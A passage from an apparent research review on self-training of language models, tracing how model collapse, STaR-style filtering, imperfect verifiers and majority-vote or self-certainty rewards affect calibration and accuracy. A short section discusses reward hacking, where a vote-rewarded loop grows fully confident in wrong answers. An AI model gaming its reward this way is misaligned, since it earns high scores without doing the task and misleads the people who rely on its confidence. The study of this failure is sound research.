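Another proposed defence is to have the model filter its outputs by an internal confidence score before each round of training. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive error bounds showing that this filter can prevent collapse even when all the training data is synthetic.

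Sumit and colleagues tested a simple version in which they kept the more confident half of the answers in each round and trained on those for two passes. The drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half with the same number of training steps. The model also lost entropy faster, at 17% per round instead of 12%. A faster loss is expected because the filter selects the answers the model is least uncertain about. The model in the filtered loop became almost as overconfident as the one in the standard loop, although it trained on half as many answers.

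The size of the gap is uncertain because the filtered run has only one seed and drift in the random-half runs had a standard deviation of 0.021. The result does not contradict the proof, because Fu and colleagues bound the growth of error, not the gap between confidence and accuracy. A loop could avoid collapse and still become overconfident. Their method also scores several candidate answers per question with the fixed original model, whereas the simple version relies on a model that changes every round.

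### Correcting the temperature without labels

If self-training mainly shifts the temperature, correcting the temperature after each round should undo most of the damage to calibration. Fitting a temperature normally requires labelled questions, but Sumit and colleagues use entropy matching, which doesn't need the answers. They record the calibrated starting model's average entropy over the test questions, then choose a temperature for each later model that gives the same average.

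In all but one version of the loop, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from a temperature fitted to labels. With the focal loss, ECE fell from 0.147 under the original temperature to 0.094, compared with 0.091 with the label-fitted temperature. With half reference answers, it fell from 0.192 to 0.074. The exception was label smoothing, where ECE was 0.102, compared with 0.081 with the label-fitted temperature, possibly because smoothed targets change the shape of the predictions as well as their overall softness.

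The correction left the standard loop's ECE unchanged at 0.090, and a temperature fitted to labels gave 0.089. An overall drift of 5 points apparently adds little to the error that remains in this model after fitting a single temperature. Correction matters more for the remedies that overshoot. After entropy matching, the focal loss had roughly the same ECE as the standard loop but still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.750 compared with 0.699.

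The larger Qwen3-8B gave similar results. Training on reference answers alone gave it an ECE of 0.247 at its original temperature, and entropy matching reduced this to 0.057. In two runs of the standard loop, ECE fell from 0.086 to 0.080 and from 0.088 to 0.073. Sumit and colleagues did not repeat their comparison of losses and sampling methods at this size.

Entropy matching returns confidence to roughly its original level, which is appropriate only if accuracy has stayed about the same. Suppose self-training raised accuracy from 60% to 80% and confidence rose with it. Matching the old entropy would push confidence back to about 60%, making a calibrated model underconfident by 20 points. When self-training improves accuracy, the method would need labels or some other estimate of the new accuracy.

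Several other limits apply to the whole study. Sumit and colleagues measured confidence from option letters, and free-form answers may behave differently. Most differences in AUROC are between 0.02 and 0.04, and the p-values are not corrected for the number of comparisons. With three seeds, the researchers could not distinguish the benefit of the focal loss from that of training less.

### Perplexity over longer runs

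Experiments on collapse often run for more rounds, but they rarely measure calibration. In the best-known one, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of the training text, and the next model trained on those continuations. The model used beam search, which tracks several likely continuations at once and returns the most probable one it finds. This favours likely text even more strongly than truncated sampling does.

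"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token of real text, where lower is better. The model trained on real articles had a mean perplexity of 34, and the paper reports a loss of 20 to 28 points from training on generated text. The decline was minor when a random 10% of the original data was kept in each round. Later models wrote more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that it would hardly ever have produced. The ninth-generation model continued a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

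Perplexity cannot show whether a model has become overconfident or has lost knowledge. Suppose a model chooses between two words, gives its preferred word a probability of 70%, and is right 70% of the time. Its perplexity is 1.84. If it loses that knowledge and gives both words 50%, perplexity rises to 2.0. If it keeps its 70% accuracy but raises its confidence to 86%, perplexity also rises to 2.0.

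*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) measured perplexity over ten rounds of a similar loop with OPT-125M and GPT-2. The perplexity of a single self-trained model rose rapidly. OPT-350M started better than OPT-125M but deteriorated more in later rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text reduced the deterioration.

Hodel and West also divided the same amount of data among several models, then pooled and shuffled the models' outputs for the next round. Sixteen models started with a higher perplexity than one model but improved over time, and four models had the lowest average perplexity over ten rounds. Hodel and West suggest that models with different training data can still learn something from each other's text. They did not measure confidence, so it is unknown whether pooling also prevents overconfidence.

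### Diversity and the speed of collapse

Researchers have also used long runs to measure how repetitive the text becomes. *No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for six generations on documents the model had written itself. The main measure is an entropy rate computed from the text alone, based on the length of the shortest word sequence starting at each position that has not appeared earlier in the document. Longer sequences mean more repetition and a lower entropy rate. In each generation, the model wrote 80 documents and trained on 40. The final entropy rate was 0.79 bits per word when the 40 were chosen at random and 1.43 when they were the least repetitive.

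Mitchell also tried selecting the documents with the highest average token entropy, where the model was least confident. This gave no significant improvement in vocabulary, repeated phrases or the number of distinct three-word sequences. After one round of training, the standard deviation of token entropy across documents had fallen from 2.17 to 0.13. The model was about equally confident on all of them, so ranking them by confidence was close to choosing at random. Confidence may therefore quickly stop being useful for selection, although differences in confidence may not shrink in the same way for short answers as for long documents.

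Token entropy is one form of confidence, but Mitchell did not compare it with accuracy. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending of a short passage, fell from 72.9% to about 67% in one round and then to about 65%. It did not fall significantly on a broad exam benchmark or on grade-school mathematics. A model whose accuracy on exam questions stays stable, as in the five-round study, may therefore still have become worse at other tasks.

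How fast a loop deteriorates depends partly on whether each generation starts from the original model or continues training the latest one. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, ran 50 generations both ways. They represented each response as a vector and measured how widely the vectors spread out. The measure fell by 151 with restarts and by 1,537 without them, and the decline without restarts became much faster at around generation 20. They suggest that the model's predictions became so sharp that sampling was nearly deterministic. This resembles the feedback between truncation and confidence in the five-round study, but they measured only the spread of the responses.

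A software setting can also cause a rapid loss of diversity. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, studied vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. If a user gives a whole batch of prompts one random seed, every prompt receives the same random draws, and if the seed stays fixed, the same draws return in the next round. Any phrase these draws tend to select appears in many answers. Training on those answers makes the phrase more likely, and the same draws then tend to select it again.

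For StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds when the seed stayed the same, but ended at 0.95 when the seed changed every round. Seven models lost diversity quickly under the repeated seed, but all seven kept a share of at least 0.98 when each prompt had its own seed. Restarting every round from the original weights did not prevent the loss of diversity.

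Reusing the same random seed makes sampling errors push the model consistently in one direction, when they would otherwise partly cancel. Some reports of very fast collapse may therefore be due more to the sampling software than to self-training itself. Even with independent seeds, though, three of the eight models that Liu and Han tested became incoherent within three rounds, while their diversity scores stayed high.

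### Signs of overconfidence after nine rounds

The clearest sign of overconfidence in a longer run comes from *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026), which trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations while varying the sampling temperature and truncation. The entropy in most of this work measures how evenly a text uses its words, not the entropy of the model's predictions. Without truncation, this word entropy fell by 3.4 bits when the training samples were generated at a temperature of 0.7, stayed almost unchanged at 1 and rose by 4.4 bits at 1.25. Perplexity on human text rose in all three cases, by factors of 12, 4 and 45. Recursive training can therefore damage a model whether its text becomes more or less varied.

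Another experiment compared different levels of truncation at a temperature of 1. With top-p at 0.80, perplexity on a Jane Austen novel the model had not trained on rose from 50 to 2,189. Adding 10% real text to a loop with milder truncation limited perplexity to 82. Srivastava reports that models trained on truncated samples became more confident on human text while assigning that text a lower likelihood.

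Together, these two changes indicate growing overconfidence. If a model's predicted probabilities $p$ match the frequencies of the tokens $y$ that actually follow, its average loss equals its average entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p_y] = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] .$$

Becoming more confident should then lower a model's loss, but here the loss rose. This agrees with the five-round study, in which truncation also contributed to sharpening. But the evidence comes from predicting the next token of human prose, and a model's confidence in its answers to questions could change by a different amount.

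## Language models trained on answers checked as correct: STaR and expert iteration

The unfiltered loop of Sumit and colleagues made a model more confident but not more accurate. If a loop keeps only correct answers, accuracy can rise too, and the extra confidence may be justified. Calibration then depends on whether accuracy on new questions rises as fast as confidence. Several studies have tracked accuracy and variety over many rounds of training on checked answers. The most direct evidence on calibration comes from a comparison of six models before and after three rounds, in which only one became clearly worse calibrated.

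### What the check changes

In an unchecked loop, the pushes from right and wrong sampled answers cancel on average. A check removes the pushes from wrong answers. If $p$ is the chance that the model answers a question correctly, each right answer raises the log-odds of answering correctly in proportion to $1-p$. The average push is then proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the model is always right or always wrong, positive otherwise, and largest at $p = 50\%$. Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped competition mathematics problems by how often the original model solved them. Accuracy rose in every group, but most for problems with a success rate between 25% and 75%. The gains on easy problems may have been smaller partly because those problems had little room to improve.

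If the model fits the kept answers perfectly, its new distribution is its earlier one conditioned on the answer being correct. On the training questions it is then always right and fully confident, so it is calibrated. If the check is exact, one round is enough, because a second would find no wrong answers to remove. More rounds help in practice because each round fits the kept answers only partly, and training on some problems improves the model on others. Later rounds can therefore include solutions to problems that the model could not solve before.

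Confidence and accuracy need not rise together on new questions. The model may become more confident in a wrong answer, and the training data contain no wrong answers from which it could learn to be less confident. Singh and colleagues found that accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, while accuracy on test problems mostly levelled off. They did not measure calibration, but if confidence on new problems follows accuracy on the training problems, each extra round would add overconfidence.

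### An easy question and a hard one

For each problem in MATH, a dataset of competition problems, Singh and colleagues sample 32 solutions and keep at most ten correct ones, so that easy problems don't dominate the training data. Suppose a calibrated model solves an easy question in 90% of its attempts and a hard one in 10%. The table shows what each question would contribute with and without the cap.

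| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions out of 32, on average | 28.8 | 3.2 |
| Share of the kept data, no cap | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the kept data, cap of ten | 76% | 24% |
| First push on the log-odds per kept solution | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total first push, no cap | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Total first push, cap of ten | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Without a cap, the easy question supplies nine-tenths of the data. Each solution to the hard question changes the model more, so the two questions have equal total effects at first. But this calculation gives each question its own parameter, whereas a real network shares its weights across questions, and most of the text used to train them would come from easy ones.

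Filtering also removes evidence of how difficult each question was. The model failed the hard question about 29 times out of 32, but those attempts are discarded, and the three that remain look as reliable as the solutions to the easy question. A model that fits all the kept solutions closely will assign a probability near 1 to its answers on both questions.

In a bad case, the model is still this certain on new questions but less accurate. Suppose the trained model gives 95% confidence to every answer and is right on 95% of new easy questions and 30% of new hard ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy has risen from 50% to 62.5%. But its ECE has risen from zero to 0.325, and its AUROC has fallen from 0.90 to 0.50 because its confidence no longer distinguishes easy questions from hard ones.

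### Accuracy from round to round

Zelikman and colleagues ran some of the longest loops of training on checked answers, using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In one experiment, the model learned to add two numbers of up to five digits by writing out each step. At first it added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, and one round with hints raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of all sums right. Without hints, it generally did poorly on sums of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter.

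Progress was much slower on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy went from 3.1% to 10.1% over 36 rounds without hints, and another ten rounds with hints brought it to 10.7%. The final model without hints had trained on solutions to only 25% of the training problems, because it never answered the rest correctly. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, adding hints raised the share of training questions used from 70% to 87% and accuracy from 69% to 73%.

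Long loops of this kind can also repeat the same data many times. Zelikman and colleagues lengthened training by 20% each round, reaching 7,912 steps in round 30. The model trained on solutions to a quarter of GSM8K's training problems, which is fewer than 1,900, so it must have gone over each one at least four times in that round. Repeated training on the same solutions makes a model more confident even when every answer is right, but the study did not track confidence.

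Singh and colleagues ran up to three rounds of their method, ReST-EM, on PaLM 2, a family of much larger Google models. Accuracy improved most in the first round. On MATH, the largest model reached about 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, so the later rounds helped slightly more than extra samples from the original model. On APPS, a set of programming problems, accuracy fell in the second round. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS has only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 in MATH.

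Wu, Li and Liu (2024) made the broadest of these comparisons in *Progress or Regress?*, testing three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks. They first fine-tuned each model on the solutions supplied with the dataset. In each later round, the current model wrote 50 answers per problem, and they continued training it on the correct ones. The table gives accuracy after the initial fine-tuning and in the best later round.

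| | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.4% → 72.2% | 73.4% → 77.8% | 75.4% → 78.1% |
| GSM8K | 41.6% → 53.9% | 61.8% → 68.9% | 66.4% → 69.1% |
| MATH | 5.9% → 8.1% | 11.6% → 15.4% | 15.3% → 18.7% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 19.0% → 21.4% | 35.2% → 35.8% | 44.2% → 44.8% |

Accuracy generally levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. Some of the gains are tiny, such as an increase of 0.6 points on MBPP, which is three of its 500 test problems. Choosing the best round by test accuracy inflates even that figure.

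### Fewer ways to be right

Wu and colleagues also examined the test problems that a later Mistral-7B model got right and the first fine-tuned model got wrong when each gave its single most likely answer. Given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the first model solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that the loop mostly made the model better at selecting answers it could already produce.

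This test sets a low bar for "could already produce". A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, random guessing would almost certainly find the right answer at least once in 64 attempts. Going from 5% to reliable success is a large improvement for a user who asks once, and it would also justify much higher confidence.

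Along with the improvement, Mistral-7B's answers, both right and wrong, became less varied in wording, meaning and equations over the rounds. The loss of variety among wrong answers is a problem for anyone who measures confidence by agreement among samples, because a model that keeps making the same mistake will score as highly confident.

Wu and colleagues tried two alternatives that also use wrong answers. One trains the model on pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, raising the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. The other alternates this with ordinary training on right answers. Variety still fell with both methods. They also tested models trained on GSM8K on algebra problems from MATH, where accuracy fell over the rounds with ordinary training on right answers but rose with training on pairs. The gain was mainly on the easier problems, and the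 gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels widened.

A loss of variety need not reduce the number of problems a model can solve. Singh and colleagues found that training raised the largest PaLM 2 model's pass@k at every $k$ they tested, usually most at $k = 1$. Taking the most common answer among 64 samples gave it 48.8% on MATH, compared with 41.9% for a single answer after three rounds, so its samples still varied. Their loop was short, restarted from the original model each round and capped the solutions per problem. Their baseline was a model without fine-tuning, whereas Wu and colleagues started from one already trained on the task.

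In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a longer loop with continued training, using Mistral-7B on MATH for nine rounds with 32 solutions per problem. They measured pass@32 and how often the 32 samples contained at least four different correct solutions.

| Training method | pass@1 | pass@32 | Four different correct solutions in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions only | 17.0% | 60.8% | 31.2% |
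| Loop with a check on the final answer | 23.0% | 57.2% | 38.2% |
| Loop that also scores each step | 23.2% | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| B-STaR | 27.8% | 67.2% | 42.2% |

When only the final answer was checked, the model solved fewer problems at least once than the model trained on human solutions, but solved more problems repeatedly, as one would expect from data that overrepresent easy questions. The measures of repeated success rose at first and then declined during training. Adding a second model that scores each reasoning step preserved more variety, perhaps because checking only the final answer favours similar lines of reasoning.

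B-STaR adjusts the sampling temperature and the minimum score for keeping a solution in every round. It chooses the settings that maximise the average of

$$\min\!\left(\frac{n'}{n^\star},\,1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of solutions kept for a problem, $n'$ the number of different correct ones among them and $n^\star$ a target number. With a target of eight, keeping two correct solutions scores 0.25, and so does keeping 64 of which 16 are correct. Keeping ten of which eight are correct scores 0.8.

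B-STaR's chosen temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 in most of the later ones. A low temperature helps a weak model find correct solutions, and a higher one later keeps the solutions varied. This may explain why Zelikman and colleagues, who used a much weaker model, found that higher temperatures made training worse. B-STaR kept improving after the other loops stalled, and it did better than every fixed pair of settings that Zeng and colleagues tried. With the stronger Llama-3.1-8B, it beat the best alternative on MATH by only one point. A temperature above 1 should also counteract some of the sharpening that low-temperature sampling causes, but Zeng and colleagues did not measure calibration.

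### Calibration before and after three rounds

Yeom and colleagues provide the missing calibration figures. They ran three rounds of STaR on MATH with six models and measured confidence with their yes-or-no method. They report results for the starting and final models, but not for the rounds between.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% → 3.5% | 0.841 → 0.838 | 0.525 → 0.491 |
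| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% → 7.4% | 0.376 → 0.382 | 0.555 → 0.562 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% → 13.5% | 0.496 → 0.494 | 0.544 → 0.570 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% → 38.2% | 0.101 → 0.124 | 0.408 → 0.430 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% → 43.2% | 0.093 → 0.273 | 0.676 → 0.765 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% → 49.5% | 0.196 → 0.179 | 0.727 → 0.710 |

Yeom and colleagues describe overconfidence as a general drawback of training only on successes, but their own figures are more mixed. ECE nearly tripled for Qwen-3-4B, rose slightly for two other models and fell slightly for three. AUROC fell for only two models. The Llama models are a weak test of the claim because the training apparently changed them very little, moving their accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. Of the two models that became clearly more accurate, one became much worse calibrated and the other slightly better calibrated.

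Qwen-3-4B's AUROC improved even though its ECE got worse. Fitting a new temperature on 500 labelled test problems lowered the final ECE from 0.273 to 0.154, still well above the starting model's 0.093.

On GSM8K, which was not part of its training, the same model's ECE instead fell from 0.364 to 0.099. The starting model solved 85% of these problems, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.15 of its initial ECE, and the rest must have been underconfidence. A general rise in confidence would explain both results, since it would correct underconfidence on the easier problems and add overconfidence on the harder ones.

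Yeom and colleagues also averaged the weights of the starting and final models in different proportions. For Qwen-3-4B, a mixture with 20% of the final model had an accuracy of 41.8% and an ECE of 0.102. This was almost half of the final model's gain in accuracy, with only a twentieth of its rise in ECE. At 60%, accuracy was 42.3% and ECE was 0.191. This suggests that stopping training earlier could avoid much of the damage to calibration, although these mixtures are not the same as models from earlier rounds.

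Measuring confidence by agreement among samples gives somewhat more evidence that STaR worsens calibration. With ten samples per problem on a 500-problem subset of MATH, ECE rose for four of the six models. The increases for two Llama models were below 0.01, but ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.139 for Qwen-3-4B and from 0.079 to 0.126 for Qwen-3-8B. By the yes-or-no measure, however, Qwen-3-8B had become slightly better calibrated. STaR trains the model to produce answers but never to judge them, so there is little reason to expect the two measures to change together.

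### Training on the failures as well

Yeom and colleagues' method, EPICAR, keeps the wrong answers for a second task. Correct solutions serve as examples of reasoning, as in STaR. Every solution, right or wrong, also becomes an example in which the model must judge whether the answer is correct. Both kinds of example are pooled and trained on with the same loss. A weak model therefore trains mostly on "no" labels at first, and the share of "yes" labels grows as it improves.

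This raised AUROC above that of both the starting model and STaR for all six models on MATH. For Qwen-3-8B it rose from 0.727 to 0.797, and for Qwen-3-1.7B from 0.408, which is worse than chance, to 0.637. Accuracy was also higher than with STaR for every model except Llama-3-1B. The effect on ECE was much less consistent.

| Model | MATH: start | MATH: STaR | MATH: EPICAR | GSM8K: start | GSM8K: STaR | GSM8K: EPICAR |
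|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.841 | 0.840 | 0.922 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.303 | 0.284 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.329 | 0.338 | 0.223 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.445 | 0.541 | 0.671 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.364 | 0.099 | 0.132 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.364 |

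On MATH, EPICAR had a higher ECE than STaR for the two smallest models, and its ECE for Qwen-3-4B was still higher than before training. On GSM8K, it had a higher ECE than STaR for four of the six models. The result for Llama-3-1B is puzzling because almost all of its labels must have been "no", yet it stayed extremely overconfident and its ECE rose. Yeom and colleagues suggest that the model produced too few correct solutions to learn to tell them from incorrect ones.

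EPICAR's largest improvement, for Llama-3-3B on MATH, probably comes mostly from the model having learned that it is usually wrong. The trained model solves 8.6% of the problems, so giving every answer a confidence of 8.6% would produce an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.078, which is better than EPICAR's 0.097. EPICAR's AUROC of 0.568 means its confidence is only slightly better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

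The failures on GSM8K may have a similar cause. Qwen-3-8B was trained on MATH, where it solves about half of the problems, but it solved 89% on GSM8K. Its ECE of 0.364 there must be mostly underconfidence, since at that accuracy overconfidence could contribute no more than 0.11. The model may have carried over the proportion of "yes" labels from MATH. Yeom and colleagues instead point out that their method never directly trains the stated probability to match accuracy. Training on labelled failures improved the ranking of answers on both datasets, but the level of confidence did not transfer reliably.

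### When the verifier makes mistakes

So far the check has been nearly exact. Many tasks have only an imperfect verifier, such as another model, which accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. If it accepts answer $y$ with probability $r(y)$, and each round fits the kept answers perfectly, the model's distribution after $k$ rounds is

$$p_k(y) \propto r(y)^k\, p_0(y) .$$

A verifier that accepts right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time triples the odds of a right answer in each round. A success rate of 50% becomes 75% after one round, 90% after two, and 96% after three. Random mistakes by the verifier therefore slow the rise toward 100% but don't stop it.

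Systematic verifier mistakes do change the outcome. Suppose that on one question the verifier accepts the right answer 60% of the time and a particular wrong answer 90% of the time. If the model starts with 70% confidence in the right answer, that confidence drops to 61%, 51% and 41% over the first three rounds, and to 4% after ten. The wrong answer becomes the model's top answer in the third round, so confidence in the top answer first falls and then climbs to 96%. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer more often than the right one on one question in ten, the model ends up with 100% confidence and 90% accuracy.

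Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a related result for linear regression. A model with coefficients $\theta$ generates data, and a verifier accepts the points that lie close enough to the predictions of its own coefficients, $\theta_c$. The next model is fitted to the accepted points. Filtering makes the estimates less noisy but pulls them towards $\theta_c$. If the amount of accepted data grows each round, the model converges to $\theta_c$, even if $\theta_c$ differs from the true coefficients. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit.

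A single coefficient can illustrate how error plateaus or reverses. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's value is 12, and each round halves the model's distance from the verifier's value. A model that starts at 20 moves to 16, 14 and 13, and its error shrinks towards 2. A model that starts at 4 moves to 8, 10, 11 and 11.5, so its error falls from 6 to zero in two rounds, then grows towards 2. Both models end up more accurate than they began, but the second is most accurate if training stops after round two.

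Yi and colleagues found both patterns in an image generator that started with 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a second network, the verifier, picked out the 10% of generated images that looked most real. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the best model scored 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off earlier and in some cases got worse again.

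Yi and colleagues also ran 15 rounds with SmolLM2-135M, a small language model that summarised news articles. The filter kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose and then levelled off without falling, while an unfiltered loop made no real progress. They did not measure calibration in any of these experiments.

Reasoning tasks have imperfect checks too, because bad reasoning can lead to a correct final answer. On five-option questions, a model that can work out 40% of the answers and guesses the rest gets 52% right, and lucky guesses make up 23% of the data it keeps. Singh and colleagues found in early trials that STaR's hints produced many more solutions with correct answers but bad reasoning. Training on them may teach the model to present a guess as confidently as an answer it has worked out.

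The program that checks answers can also mark correct ones as wrong. To prevent this, Yeom and colleagues force each solution to end with an answer in a standard format. Without this step, Llama-3-8B's accuracy after training was 2.6% instead of 14.5%, and its ECE was 0.580 instead of 0.415. Qwen-3-8B's accuracy was less than two points lower without it, and its ECE was 0.152 instead of 0.133.

An evaluation that uses the same verifier as training can miss that verifier's systematic errors. In the earlier example, where the verifier favours a wrong answer on one question in ten, the final model would appear 100% accurate and perfectly calibrated when scored by the verifier, but its ECE would be 0.10 when scored against an independent set of correct answers.

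## Language models that judge their own answers: votes, confidence and self-feedback

When there is no answer key, researchers can use the model itself as the verifier. The model answers each question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one, or the answers the model was most confident in. The verifier changes with the model, so its mistakes can grow from round to round. The reward is also a measure of confidence, so successful training almost has to make the model more confident. Accuracy often rises too, but usually by less, and in several long runs it later collapsed. Studies of this kind of training mostly track accuracy and agreement among the model's answers instead of ECE, so much of the evidence on calibration is indirect.

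### Reinforcement learning as many small rounds

Most of these loops use reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. Each step is a small round of self-training, with one batch of questions and one small update. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, use 64 questions per step and normally run 496 steps, whereas the STaR comparison in the previous section had three rounds. Because each step trains on fresh samples, these loops avoid the sharpening that comes from fitting the same answer repeatedly, but the reward itself also pushes the model in a consistent direction.

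For a majority-vote reward, Rahman and colleagues sample 16 answers to each question and treat the most common one as correct. An answer earns $r_i = 1$ if it matches and 0 if it does not. They then use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method that compares each reward with the others for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} .$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If five of eight answers match the vote, the mean is 0.625, so the numerator is 0.375 for the matching answers and −0.625 for the others. Training therefore pushes the model towards agreement until all eight answers match, at which point every numerator is zero and the question has no effect on the update.

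Other loops reward confidence directly. Self-certainty, which Rahman and colleagues also test, is the average over the $n$ tokens of a response of

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_i) ,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted distribution for token $i$, $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. With only two possible tokens, a 70/30 split scores 0.09 and a 99/1 split scores 1.61. A vote reward can't exceed 1, but self-certainty has no upper limit, so a model can keep earning more by becoming more certain even after all its answers agree. The formula also ignores whether the final answer is right.

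### Why sharpening can help at all

A model's own outputs contain no new information about the task, so it is not obvious why training on them should raise accuracy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that a model may contain knowledge that is hard to reach by ordinary sampling. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known efficient method always works.

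For example, suppose the first token of a response is X with probability 60% or Y with probability 40%, and X has two equally likely continuations while Y has only one. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces a response that starts with X and has a probability of 30%, but the response that starts with Y has a probability of 40%. Training can teach the model to produce the more likely response directly, without a search.

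Huang, Block and colleagues call any score computed from the original model a self-reward. Sharpening means moving the model towards responses with a higher self-reward. Their theory mainly uses the log-probability of the whole response, $\log \pi_0(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model. They study two ways of sharpening. One samples $N$ responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable, and fine-tunes the model on it. The other uses reinforcement learning to maximise the average self-reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. Its exact solution is

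$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_0(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta} .$$

This is the original model sampled at a temperature of $\beta/(1+\beta)$, applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. At $\beta = 1$, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the most likely response.

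Huang, Block and colleagues prove that the fine-tuning method works if the original model has enough coverage, meaning that it already gives the best responses enough probability for sampling to find them. For example, a response with a probability of 1% has only a 39% chance of appearing in 50 samples. In theory, reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can work without this condition.

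The theorems show that training can reach the responses the model scores highest, but only experiments can show whether those responses are correct. In experiments with seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 samples often gave higher accuracy than choosing the most likely token at each step. For Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning on the selected responses also improved accuracy, so a model can keep some of the accuracy gain without the extra sampling.

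### Three answers and a repeated vote

In this theory the self-reward comes from a fixed original model, whereas a majority-vote loop usually recomputes its labels from the current model. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that if such a loop rewards only the most common sampled answer to a question, the probability of the model's top answer converges to 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. When it is wrong, they call the result reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing the intended task.

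Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50%, B 30% and C 20%. The vote is large enough that A always wins, and each round doubles the odds of A against the other two. If A is right, the chance that a sampled answer is correct rises from 50% to 97% in five rounds. If B is right, it falls from 30% to 2%. Agreement reaches 97% in both cases, so agreement alone cannot show whether the model has become more accurate.

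The effect on calibration depends on how often A is right across questions of this kind. The last two columns show the effect for a model that starts out calibrated and one that starts out underconfident.

| Rounds | A | B | C | ECE if A is right on 50% of questions | ECE if A is right on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 67% | 20% | 13% | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
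| 3 | 89% | 7% | 4% | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The underconfident model becomes better calibrated for three rounds, then overconfident. The other model's calibration worsens from the start, although its accuracy may seem to improve. If B is right on 30% of the questions and C on 20%, a single sampled answer is right 38% of the time at first and 49% after five rounds. The majority answer is right on 50% of the questions throughout, so the model has only learned to give that answer more often.

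Real votes are noisier. With three samples and ties broken at random, A wins 56% of the votes, B 28% and C 16%. A few lucky early wins could put B ahead, and later votes would then favour B. A strong enough penalty on distance from the original model could also keep the model from becoming certain of A. With a fixed penalty of weight $\beta$, the best solution multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Rahman and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, giving a factor of $e^{1000}$, so their penalty would do little to limit confidence.

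### Agreement rises faster than accuracy

Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, reported that majority-vote training typically brings early gains, sometimes as large as those from true labels, but performance can collapse when training continues. Later studies have measured agreement and accuracy during training.

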